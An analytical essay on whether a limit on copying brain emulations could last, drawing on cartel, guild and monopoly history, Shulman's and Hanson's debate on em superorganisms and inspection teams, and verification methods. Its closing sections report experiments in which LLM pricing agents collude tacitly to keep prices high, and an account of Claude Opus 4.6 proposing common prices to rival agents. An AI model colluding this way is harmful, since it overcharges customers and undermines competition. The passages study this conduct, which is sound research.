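The diamond company De Beers is the best example of a lasting private cartel. Levenstein and Suslow count a hundred years from the cartel's formation to its first breakdown. The leading firm's market share fell only from nearly 100% in 1880 to 80% in 1994.

De Beers began by buying up the South African mines in the 1880s. When others found diamonds elsewhere, it bought their stones and sold everything through one organisation, so producers had little chance to undercut one another. It kept a large stockpile, which let it hold back stones when demand was weak and threaten anyone who left. When Zaire began selling independently in 1981, De Beers released similar stones from its stockpile, the price fell, and Zaire returned two years later. The South African state also helped the company by making it a crime to hold uncut diamonds without a licence.

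New supply eventually became too large for De Beers to buy. In the 1990s Russia sold many diamonds outside the De Beers system, Australia's Argyle mine left it, and Canada opened mines of its own. Holding back stones for everyone else's benefit became very expensive, and in 2000 De Beers gave up trying to control the market. Legal action then made it harder to regain control. De Beers pleaded guilty in the United States in 2004 to fixing the price of industrial diamonds, and under pressure from the European Commission it agreed in 2006 to stop buying from Alrosa, its main Russian rival.

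Laboratories can now make gem diamonds in quantity. Anyone with the right machines can enter the business without owning a mine, and the price of these stones has fallen steeply towards the cost of making them. Copied workers would be much more like laboratory diamonds than like mined ones.

### Centuries of competition, or two years of it

If cartels collapsed at Harrington and Wei's rate of 17% a year, a cartel would have a 16% chance of surviving ten years and about a 1 in 120 million chance of surviving a century. De Beers shows that the second figure can't be right for every cartel. A forecaster looking centuries ahead needs to know how many cartels are unusually durable, and the average rate gives almost no information about that.

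Suppose 90% of cartels have a 20% chance of ending each year and the other 10% have a 2% chance. The average is then about 18%, close to the real estimate, but roughly 1 cartel in 75 would still exist after a century. With thousands of industries, a few would probably have very old cartels at any time. But a worldwide limit on copying would have to hold in nearly every industry at once. Repeated attempts would help somewhat, as they did in copper, but copper sellers still competed for most of the 99 years.

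Hanson's em era might last only a year or two, so a cartel that existed at the start might survive it. With a 17% chance of collapsing each year, the cartel would have a 69% chance of lasting two years. But these rates come from firms run by people. If ems who think a thousand times faster also quarrelled and renegotiated a thousand times as often, a cartel life of 5.8 years would shrink to about two days.

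Governments would also have to decide whether to treat the agreement as union bargaining or price-fixing. Many countries exempt trade unions from antitrust law, and a group of clans that held out for higher wages could claim to be a union. If courts treated the agreement as price-fixing, any clan that wanted to leave could confess and seek amnesty.

The clans could probably watch one another more closely than vitamin makers did, perhaps with pricing software, but closer monitoring would not keep newcomers out. Chinese producers of vitamin B6 took about two years to increase their share sixteenfold. An outsider whose output doubled every month could grow that much in four months.

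## Guilds, state monopolies and rivalry between states

A private cartel usually can't keep newcomers out of its trade by itself, but for centuries European rulers kept them out on behalf of guilds, which were associations of people in the same occupation. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, reports that guilds of merchants and craftsmen had spread across much of Europe by the thirteenth century. For the next 300 to 600 years, anyone who wanted to practise a trade in most European towns needed a licence from its guild.

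Even guilds in decline lasted much longer than modern cartels. Only a quarter of the English guilds of 1500 survived to 1600, a loss of about 1.4% a year. Of the American cartels that Harrington and Wei studied, about 17% ended each year. Anyone who assumes that competition soon breaks down every restraint has to explain this difference.

### Rulers who took a share

A guild's members had the sole right to make or sell certain goods in a certain area. In seventeenth-century Paris, a city of half a million people, the clockmakers' guild allowed at most 72 masters. *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds* draws on Ogilvie's database of 17,384 observations from 23 European societies over nine centuries. Of these, 12,051 describe what a guild did at a particular time and place, and the rest are figures. Entry fees averaged more than a year's income, and almost all guilds excluded women and Jews.

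Public courts enforced these rules. In 1669 a town court fined a weaver for letting a female servant weave. The fine equalled a maidservant's average yearly wage. In 1662 a court in Bohemia fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild. In return, guilds gave rulers gifts, loans, political support and help with collecting taxes. The arrangement harmed customers and would-be competitors, who were too numerous and scattered to organise against it.

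A similar bargain could work for ems. If a government enforced the earlier limit of 4,000 copies in return for a quarter of the owners' profit of 20,000 an hour, it would collect 5,000 an hour and so have its own reason to look for hidden copies.

Workers might not benefit, however. Guild members employed trained workers called journeymen, and many guilds forbade members to attract them by offering better pay.

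### Did guilds last because they taught skills?

In *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe*, Epstein (1998) gave a different reason why guilds lasted so long. A master who spent years training a boy would lose money if the boy left as soon as he became useful, and the boy would lose out if the master taught him nothing. Guilds held both to the contract. Epstein thought their power over competition was often illusory. In Vienna in 1736, only 32% of more than 10,000 master craftsmen belonged to a guild. Guilds also struggled to stop their secrets from spreading abroad. In the 1630s, a glassmaker from Murano, near Venice, moved to England for five to ten times his earlier earnings.

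If Epstein was right, guilds may have lasted because they were useful and suppressed little. Their history would then be weak evidence that rulers can hold back competition for centuries.

Ogilvie disputes both parts of this. In Italy 60% of guilds required no training, and across Europe a third to a half of guild apprentices dropped out. Guilds also paid for lawsuits, spies and bribes to defend their privileges, which would have been a waste of money if the rules had no effect. People who broke the rules had to trade on a black market, where they risked fines and extortion.

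Prak, Crowston and colleagues, in *Access to the Trade*, found that most masters and apprentices in European towns between 1600 and 1800 were immigrants or unrelated to local masters, so guilds were less closed than their critics had supposed. But a guild can admit outsiders and still limit its numbers. De Vries (2019), reviewing Ogilvie's *The European Guilds* (2019), asks how much damage guilds did. He calls it premature to conclude that weak guilds made northwestern Europe grow faster.

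The evidence that guilds restricted competition for centuries seems strong, but how much they restricted it is much less certain. Two-thirds of Vienna's masters stayed outside its guilds. If the same share of owners could ignore a limit on copying ems, wages would stay close to the cost of running a copy.

### Companies with a charter

Rulers gave long-distance traders similar protection. In 1600 Elizabeth I granted the English East India Company a monopoly over English trade from the Cape of Good Hope to the Strait of Magellan, an area that held much of the world's population. The company kept its monopoly over trade with India until 1813 and over tea from China until 1833.

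The English East India Company's monopoly was insecure for its first 150 years. Bogart (2015), in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*, describes how James I licensed rivals in 1604 and 1607, then chartered a Scottish company in 1617 that the English company had to help buy out. Charles I backed another group and received £10,000 of its stock. In 1641 he took the East India Company's pepper, worth £63,283, as a forced loan, and the company had recovered only about a third of the money by his execution. The monopoly became secure after about 1750, when governments were more stable and could raise money more easily.

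A ruler who can enforce a monopoly can also sell exemptions from it. Similarly, a government that enforced a limit on copying might let favoured owners exceed it.

The English monopoly bound only English traders, and the Dutch, Portuguese and French went on trading in Asia. The Dutch East India Company wanted a monopoly that bound everyone. In 1621 it conquered the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg, and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants. It dominated the nutmeg trade for about a century and a half, until the French smuggled out seedlings around 1770 and the British later occupied the islands. The company could keep out foreign rivals for so long because all the nutmeg grew in one small place, whereas ems could run wherever there were suitable computers.

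### What Japan gave up

The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868, forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled Portuguese traders in the 1630s. They soon confined the Dutch to a small island at Nagasaki. Trade with China, Korea and a few other neighbours continued under tight control. These limits lasted more than two centuries.

Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains why Japanese historians reject many writers' belief that Japan gave up guns. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made this claim in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*, and readers took it as proof that a society can abandon a powerful technology. Enomoto reports that in 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had only 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Villagers used them to hunt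 and to protect their crops from boar and deer. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, similarly describes guns as a common part of life, used as tools or ceremonial objects depending on who owned them.

The shoguns did restrict gunmaking. They controlled who could order guns and paid some gunsmiths a stipend even when they made none. Output at Sakai, a leading gunmaking town, fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year or fewer by around 1700. But perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 guns remained in circulation.

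The use of guns against people changed more than gun ownership did. Enomoto describes an informal understanding that lords and peasants would not shoot at each other during protests. Penalties were also harsh, and an ordinance of 1610 threatened to wipe out any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Japan is therefore good evidence that a government can restrain the use of a technology for a long time when the country faces no foreign threat, but poor evidence that people will give the technology up.

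### Licences and borders today

Governments still limit who may do many jobs. In the early 1950s about 5% of American workers needed a state licence for their occupation. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that the share had reached 29%, and that a licence raised hourly pay by about 18%. Later studies found smaller effects, of around 7.5% in the United States and 4% in the European Union. About 22% of workers in the European Union need a licence. Some licences protect the public from bad doctors or electricians, but they also reduce competition.

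Licensing spread even though American workers and firms can move freely between states. A state that licenses barbers loses little business to its neighbours, since few people cross a state border for a haircut.

Immigration controls restrict competition much more. Almost every country limits which foreigners may work there, although no world treaty requires it. The United Nations counted 304 million people living outside their country of birth in 2024, or 3.7% of the world's population. Gallup's surveys suggest that about 900 million adults would like to move permanently to another country. Michael Clemens, Claudio Montenegro and Lant Pritchett compared workers in 42 countries with immigrants in the United States from the same countries. They estimated in 2019 that barriers to moving cost a low-skilled man at least $13,700 a year.

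### What ended the older restraints

| Restraint | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Guild licensing in most European towns | 300–600 years | Domestic politics, French conquest and later reforms |
| English monopoly on trade with India | 1600–1813 | Lobbying by other British merchants, during a war |
| Dutch nutmeg monopoly | About 1621 to the late 1700s | Smuggled plants and British occupation |
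| Japan's limits on foreign trade | 1630s–1850s | American warships |

The East India Company lost its privileges mainly through politics at home. UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858* notes that Parliament renewed the company's charter for only twenty years at a time, which gave opponents a regular chance to challenge it. To explain the company's losses in 1813, Bogart points to a stronger free-trade lobby, a government with better sources of tax, and the assassination of the prime minister in 1812, after which the company had fewer supporters in the House of Commons. Foreign rivals mattered indirectly, as CAPASIA's *Free Trade, the Abolition of Monopoly* links the 1813 decision to the government's wish to strengthen the economy during the war with Napoleon. Eyles, in *Abolition of the East India Company's monopoly, 1833*, credits the final step mostly to vocal free traders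 in British ports and industrial towns.

New technology weakened some restraints, but governments often protected them for a long time. One kind of ribbon loom was up to eight times as productive as a hand loom. Epstein recounts that Danzig suppressed it around 1579, but an inventor patented it in Holland in 1604 and weavers were using it in London about ten years later. Ogilvie writes that most European governments then blocked imports of the cheap ribbons it made. New York limited the number of taxi permits from 1937, and by 2014 a permit cost more than $1 million. Ride-hailing apps such as Uber cut the price to under $200,000 within a few years. In 2018 the city also limited the number of ride-hailing cars.

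Foreign military pressure ended other restraints. France abolished its guilds in 1791 and later those of countries it conquered. Prussian reformers opened most trades to everyone in 1810 because they wanted a stronger state, four years after Napoleon crushed Prussia's army. Japan signed its first treaty with the United States in 1854, under threat from Commodore Matthew Perry's warships, and the shogunate fell fourteen years later.

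### Europe's many rulers

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that rivalry of this kind made modern economic growth possible. Rome once ruled about 80% of Europe's people, but no later state ruled more than about 20% for long. Competing rulers needed money, ships and skilled workers, so they had to bargain with merchants and take in one another's exiles. In China, where one empire usually ruled most of the population, the Ming dynasty could ban private overseas trade for most of two centuries.

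The economic historian Joel Mokyr makes a similar argument about ideas in *A Culture of Growth* (2016). A European thinker censored by one ruler could move to another country or publish there. Mokyr has also tried to explain Cardwell's law, the observation that no country stays at the forefront of technology for long. In his account, people who profit from existing methods eventually persuade their government to block new ones. If there are several countries, progress can continue in any that has not yet blocked it. Likewise, on a smaller scale, textile manufacturers in the Rhineland got factory permits from neighbouring states when local guilds opposed them.

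Fragmentation can't be the whole explanation, because Europe already had many rulers when guilds were spreading in the thirteenth century. War could strengthen monopolies, since kings needed loans from the companies they protected. Rivalry seems to have mattered most once one state had become much richer or better armed than the others.

Guilds and chartered companies lasted a long time, but economies grew slowly then. Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about once every thousand years in the farming era, so two centuries of restraint covered about a fifth of a doubling. If the economy doubled every month, a fifth of a doubling would take about six days. The long lives of these institutions are therefore weak evidence that a limit on copying would survive very fast growth.

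### Why borders stay closed

Governments seem to have suppressed competition inside their borders for centuries, but to have had much more trouble suppressing it across them. Immigration controls are the hardest case to reconcile with this claim. The United States set tight quotas in 1921 and 1924, and nearly every government now restricts wage competition from migrants. At a doubling time of 15 years, the world economy has doubled six or seven times since the 1920s, yet no country has opened its borders, outgrown the rest and forced them to do the same.

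One reason is that the migrants get most of the gain. Suppose a country has 10 million people who each earn $50,000 a year. It admits another 10 million, who earned $4,000 at home and now earn $20,000. The country's output rises by 40%, but nearly all the increase goes to the newcomers, so existing voters have little reason to let them in. An em's owner, by contrast, could keep everything a copy earned above its running cost. The Gulf states are a closer parallel to ems. Most people in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, many on temporary visas that give them few rights, so employers and citizens keep more of the gain. Even so, other countries have not had to copy them.

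A country can also benefit from immigration controls whatever its neighbours do. If it keeps foreign builders out, local builders face less competition. But a ban on copying ems would protect wages only if other countries joined it.

Foreign workers already compete across closed borders by making goods for export. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that Chinese imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. Ems abroad would be more like these workers than like migrants. A government could still require licences for some remote services, as American states generally do for doctors who treat patients by video, but tracing em labour in imported goods would remain a problem.

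Immigration controls are a weak exception to the claim, since each government enforces its own rule at its own border and doesn't need the others to cooperate. The end of the Atlantic slave trade is a more serious exception. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, then used its navy, payments and treaties to stop everyone else's. This took about sixty years, and roughly a quarter of all enslaved Africans shipped across the Atlantic left after the British ban. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the effort cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year. A dominant state can therefore suppress a profitable trade far beyond its borders, but doing so may be expensive and take decades.

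### A world with no outside

A world government would have no foreign rivals that could send warships, as the United States did to Japan, or adopt a loom it had banned. If Mokyr is right about Cardwell's law, people who profit from old methods might eventually block new ones everywhere. Some restraints on new methods could then last much longer than any in the past.

Without rivalry between states, other pressures on guilds and monopolies would remain. Birmingham and Manchester, which had no guilds or only powerless ones, outgrew England's guild towns although the same king ruled them all. The East India Company lost its monopoly partly because merchants from other British ports lobbied against it. A world government would keep both pressures if it let its regions compete and its citizens lobby and vote, but it might keep neither if it controlled every region closely.

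A government without rivals would also have a reason to restrict copying, even if it cared nothing for ems. Suppose a world government cared only about revenue and charged owners a tax on each copy. In the earlier example, a tax of 4.50 an hour per copy would raise the most revenue, 20,250 an hour. Owners would then stop at 4,500 copies, as a single owner would without the tax. If there were two governments and owners could move freely between them, each would gain by charging slightly less than the other, until the tax almost disappeared and owners ran nearly 9,000 copies. But the world government would take 4.50 of the 6.50 that each copy earned an hour, leaving just enough to keep the copy running.

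## Whether new technology would make coordination easier

Past failures are a good guide to the future only if their causes persist. Better monitoring might have exposed the Soviet germ-weapons programme years before a defector did. But it would have done little to preserve the Kyoto Protocol, which Canada left openly, or the naval treaties, which Japan ended with two years' notice. Among the industries that Levenstein and Suslow studied, newcomers ended over a third of the cartels and cheating ended fewer than a tenth. A forecaster who expects technology to help therefore has to say which cause of failure it would remove, and whether it would add new ones.

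### Copies that police one another

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that ems could make global coordination easier. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. For example, a member might agree to work for an hour and then let its owner delete it.

The argument starts from the difficulty of trusting police officers. A government can't see into an applicant's mind, and an honest recruit may later become corrupt. With an em, a software emulation of a human brain, the government could save one state of the mind and test copies of it exhaustively by staging temptations and watching the software directly as the copies responded. Every later copy would start with the tested motives. To stop experience from changing those motives, the government would replace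 each copy with a fresh one after a short time.

It could staff its army, police and civil service this way, perhaps with one officer for every other resident. Shulman notes that such a force could enforce a liberal constitution or limits on copying, but also a permanent tyranny.

The next step is a treaty between two states that distrust each other, each run by copies of a different person. Each state would put copies of its own person on joint inspection teams. The inspectors would run inside a program whose code both states could read, which would protect them from tampering. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently, but only in public messages too short to hide secret information. After an inspection, the team would be reset to a version saved beforehand and remember nothing. An inspector could therefore search a rival's military base without taking home the secrets that, in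 Coe and Vaynman's account, states refuse inspections to protect. Shulman thinks more and more groups could join such teams until together they formed a singleton.

Competition would favour superorganisms even if few people wanted them. An owner could save a worker at its most alert and use a fresh copy for each short task, which might raise productivity severalfold. Once wages were close to the cost of running an em, even a modest advantage would let one group outbid the others for hardware. Countries that allowed this might soon outgrow or conquer those that forbade it. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight, because a group that lost 90% of its members in a nuclear exchange could soon replace them.

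Shulman therefore accepts much of Hanson's argument about holdouts but concludes that the competition that defeats national bans would favour groups that might be able to end that competition.

### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson grants that copies of one highly trained worker would find it a bit easier to coordinate, but he doubts that this would extend to the whole world. Successful systems have often enforced shared values on small scales but much less on large ones. For example, a brain is more united than a species, and a firm is more united than a nation. The parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, so their values can drift apart, and finding and correcting every difference may take a lot of resources. People can also coordinate badly even when they want exactly the same thing.

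Uniformity could also slow innovation. If copies learn different jobs, it may be hard to merge what they have learned into one mind. An owner who keeps a single version must then use an all-rounder for every job. If the all-rounder did each job 80% as well as a specialist, the owner would produce a fifth less than a rival who employed specialists.

Hanson also thinks that property, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains with little effort, and he sees no free gain from relying on shared values instead. An em could agree, before anyone copied it, that the copy would start with a certain sum and stop running when it could no longer earn enough to cover its costs. The owner would need a court to enforce the deal, but would not need the worker to be devoted to the group. Ems would need property rights anyway to protect them from theft by outsiders, so applying the same rights between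 copies would take little extra effort.

This is a good answer to the claim that superorganisms would take over most of the economy. It is less convincing as an argument against the joint inspection teams, which Hanson does not discuss. Inspectors do a narrow job for a short time, so keeping them uniform would reduce innovation only slightly. Rival states would not have to share values, since each would need to trust only its own copies. And contracts depend on courts, which can't compel sovereign states.

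Shulman's argument has gaps too. Ems with identical motives can still have conflicting interests: two copies who each care most about their own survival have reason to fight over the last computer. A superorganism needs people who would let themselves be deleted. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone would survive a machine that destroyed their body and built a duplicate elsewhere. Some people might well agree to deletion on that basis, and employers would need only a few, but many who accept the view in a survey might still refuse to be deleted.

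Identical inspectors would also share blind spots. Suppose a cheat has a 30% chance of fooling any one inspector. If ten different inspectors judge independently, the chance of fooling all of them is 0.3^10, or about 1 in 170,000. Ten copies in the same state might all fall for the same trick, so the chance could stay close to 30%. Mixed teams would help, but only to the extent that the groups on them differed.

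The most serious gap in the argument is timing. Joint teams require rival governments to already rely on ems and to have had time to test them, while their economies may be doubling every few weeks. By then, free copying might have driven wages down. Shulman accepts that ems could develop "quite inhuman values" before they managed to unite. The argument therefore supports worldwide coordination late in an em era more than at its start.

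### Two reasons why rational rivals fail to agree

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states go to war when war destroys things they could have divided between them. Assadi applies Fearon's answer to coordination more widely. The two obstacles are private information about each side's strength and the inability to make binding commitments.

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If both know that the first state would win with probability 0.6, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the first and 40 − 10 = 30 to the second. Both would prefer any division that gives the first state between 50 and 70 to war.

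Now suppose the first state has secret weapons and puts its chance of winning at 80%, while the second, unaware of them, puts the first state's chance at 40%. The first wants at least 70 and the second wants at least 50, so no division satisfies both. The first state can't solve this by announcing its strength, because a weak state would make the same claim. Showing the weapons might help the second state destroy them.

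Even if both sides agree on the odds, they may be unable to commit to a deal. If the second state hands over 60, the first may become strong enough to win the next war with probability 0.8. It could then demand more and leave the second with only 10. If the second state foresees this, it would do better to fight at once for 30.

A limit on copying would face both obstacles. States would have private information about how many copies their owners were hiding, and a state could promise to keep the limit and then break it after growing stronger.

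### Proving something without revealing everything

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Assadi suggests that such tools might one day let a state reveal only the information needed for a bargain. For example, a state might prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without exposing the weapons it would use.

Researchers have proposed similar methods for checking compliance with AI agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs, taps on network connections, tamper-resistant enclosures and confidential computing, which protects data while a machine processes it. These methods work best on computers that inspectors know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates finding computers from checking that known ones are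 not running a large training job.

That first task could be the harder one for ems. In the earlier example, suppose the registered computers stay within the limit of 4,000 copies, but hidden computers run another 450. The wage falls only from 7 to 6.55. If the hidden copies then doubled every month, the wage would fall to 2 in about three and a half months, even though every proof about the registered computers was correct.

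Reliable lie detection might help leaders verify each other's intentions. Assadi notes that current methods are not very reliable, but a better one could let a leader prove that she was willing to fight or meant to keep a promise. It could not show what her successor would do. She could also pass the test while denying the existence of a secret programme that her officials had hidden from her.

AI negotiators might prevent some mistakes. Assadi suggests that German, Russian and Austrian leaders might have avoided the First World War if they had realised it would not stay limited. An AI assistant could work out consequences, compare complicated packages of terms and negotiate without anger. But the two owners in the prisoner's dilemma were not making a mistake, so a better adviser would not help them.

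### Making promises binding

One way to bind the parties is a deposit. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty place large sums in escrow with a third party and lose the money if they break the treaty. For the two owners, a deposit of just over 2,000 for each hour of the agreement would be enough, because an owner who expanded alone would make 12,000 but lose the deposit, ending up with less than the 10,000 from holding back.

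Somebody has to hold the deposit and judge whether anyone has broken the agreement. Software can already hold digital money without a bank, though Assadi says people mostly use such services for ransomware and other crime. The deposit also has to exceed what a country could gain by cheating. A country that expected its economy to grow 64-fold in six months might willingly forfeit a deposit worth several years of its current output.

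Rivals might instead jointly build robots, which Assadi calls "treaty bots", to enforce their agreement. Each side would have to be sure that the other had not sabotaged the design. A 2015 programming contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, showed how hard this could be. Entrants had to write code that looked harmless but corrupted a test for nuclear warheads. The winning program could make the test accept an object containing very little nuclear material, so a state could get credit for dismantling a warhead it had kept. The trick might have failed in a programming language that lets people prove what a program does, but people can also misinterpret a correct proof.

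Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid these problems by showing one another their code. Assadi points out that if such systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be about as hard for them to understand as our brains are for us. He thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will help transparency more than deception.

### Speed, poverty and distance

Faster growth leaves less time to detect cheating and agree on a response. This matters less if everyone speeds up equally. Ems running at a thousand times human speed could get through a dozen years of diplomatic talks in less than five days. But if human parliaments had to ratify the result, or inspectors had to travel to distant buildings, the economy could double several times before anyone acted.

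Ems may also become easier to hide. As hardware improves, the same number of ems would fit into a smaller building and use less power, so inspectors would have less to look for.

Greater wealth could make coordination easier or harder. Assadi discusses an argument by the researcher Ben Garfinkel that richer people have less to gain from conflict, because each extra dollar they could take matters less to them. In Hanson's forecast most ems are poor, so by the same argument they would be less willing to compromise, although the owners might be very rich.

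Spreading through space would eventually make a worldwide agreement much harder. A message to Mars can take 20 minutes, which would feel like two weeks to an em running at a thousand times human speed. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, which would feel like over four thousand. Shulman therefore thinks ems would have to form a singleton before they spread out. These delays hardly affect a short em era on Earth, but they matter a great deal for forecasts of the distant future.

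### AI sellers that keep prices high

Nobody can test ems, but researchers have tested whether AI agents cooperate. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two firms its own agent based on GPT-4, a language model. In each of 300 rounds, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The agents could not talk to each other. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation.

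The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, and one brought profits close to what a monopolist would earn. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' written plans mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one. When the researchers inserted such a warning into an agent's plans, the agent set higher prices, so concern about price wars seems to have been part of the cause.

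Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. That is about 22% above the competitive price, similar to the overcharge of a typical human cartel.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested how well collusion among AI sellers survives when the sellers differ or increase in number. Keppo, Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, and made agents more or less patient by changing the period over which they were to maximise profit.

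| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The increase with three sellers is surprising, but collusion almost vanished with five. A difference in model size did little to weaken collusion, as the smaller model followed the larger one's lead and prices stayed 21% above the competitive level.

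Agents that can talk may collude more openly. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a report by Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked". *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) finds that agents tend to cooperate when they have the opportunity, though the results depend on the model and the instructions.

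### Contracts and readable programs

Cooperation is much rarer when agents meet only once. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games where individual and group interests conflict, including the prisoner's dilemma. All six models always defected when they played a game only once and without any extra mechanism. The researchers then added repetition, reputations, a mediator that players could let decide for them, or contracts that required payments between players.

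Contracts and mediators worked best in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues. In their prisoner's dilemma, players who both cooperate get 2 each, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 3. If a contract makes the betrayer give the victim 1.5, the betrayer is left with 1.5, which is less than cooperating would have brought. The experimenters' software enforced these transfers automatically, and rival states have nothing equivalent. Repeated play works without an enforcer, but it was far less effective when agents faced a variety of partners.

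Owners might be able to commit without an enforcer if their programs can read each other. In the earlier table, suppose each owner hands its decision to a program with the rule "run 2,000 copies if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise run 3,000". Both programs run 2,000 copies, and each owner makes 10. An owner who switches to a program that always runs 3,000 makes only 9, because the other program then runs 3,000 too. Neither owner has a reason to switch, even in a single round. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium in 2004.

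Requiring identical code is fragile, since a harmless difference would end cooperation. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, simulated prisoner's dilemmas in which programs had only partial information about one another, and found that more transparency led to more cooperation.

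Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could use this kind of transparency. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time. At that accuracy, it would judge ten programs in a row correctly only about 28% of the time.

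The researchers then had agents write programs, read their opponents' earlier ones and revise their own. In a simulation where more successful types multiplied, purely self-interested agents took over in a coin-collecting game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. Transparency therefore made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it. The tests involved only two players, each certain that the code it read was the code its opponent had used. By contrast, when a government publishes a law, its rivals can't be certain that its officials will follow it.

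### When each user has a separate agent

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared one AI agent serving a whole group with teams in which each person had a separate agent. They used five models and 77 scenarios, in which people shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for releasing software. The teams did worse than the single agent in all four settings.

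The computing budget was too small for everyone's jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent got 64% of the best possible result, a team whose members could send messages got 30%, and a team without messages got 7%. Many agents did nothing. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

The temptation to cheat was only part of the problem. In the group orders and bookings, a colleague's request had usually been sent before an agent completed the purchase, but the agent often hadn't read it yet. At the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from about 70% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent without those instructions. Teams also shared the computing budget better when a lead agent was told to rank jobs by value. These results are encouraging for agreements that fail through confusion, but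 they are harder to apply where a party understands the rules and gains by breaking them.

All these experiments differ greatly from a worldwide agreement. The researchers decided who could take part and enforced the rules, and no agent could use its winnings to outgrow the rest or start a war. The results may also change as models improve. The experiments are better evidence about which conditions help agents cooperate than about how likely states are to cooperate.

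These experiments do bear on Shulman's hope for identical copies. The five patient sellers that Keppo and colleagues tested were copies of one model with the same instructions, but each worked for its own firm. Their prices stayed only 3% above the competitive level. In the computing experiment, a single agent did better than a team of agents running the same model, partly because it served everyone. Copies of one trusted em might likewise compete if rival states employed them separately. To make the copies cooperate, the states would first have to agree on what they should jointly enforce.
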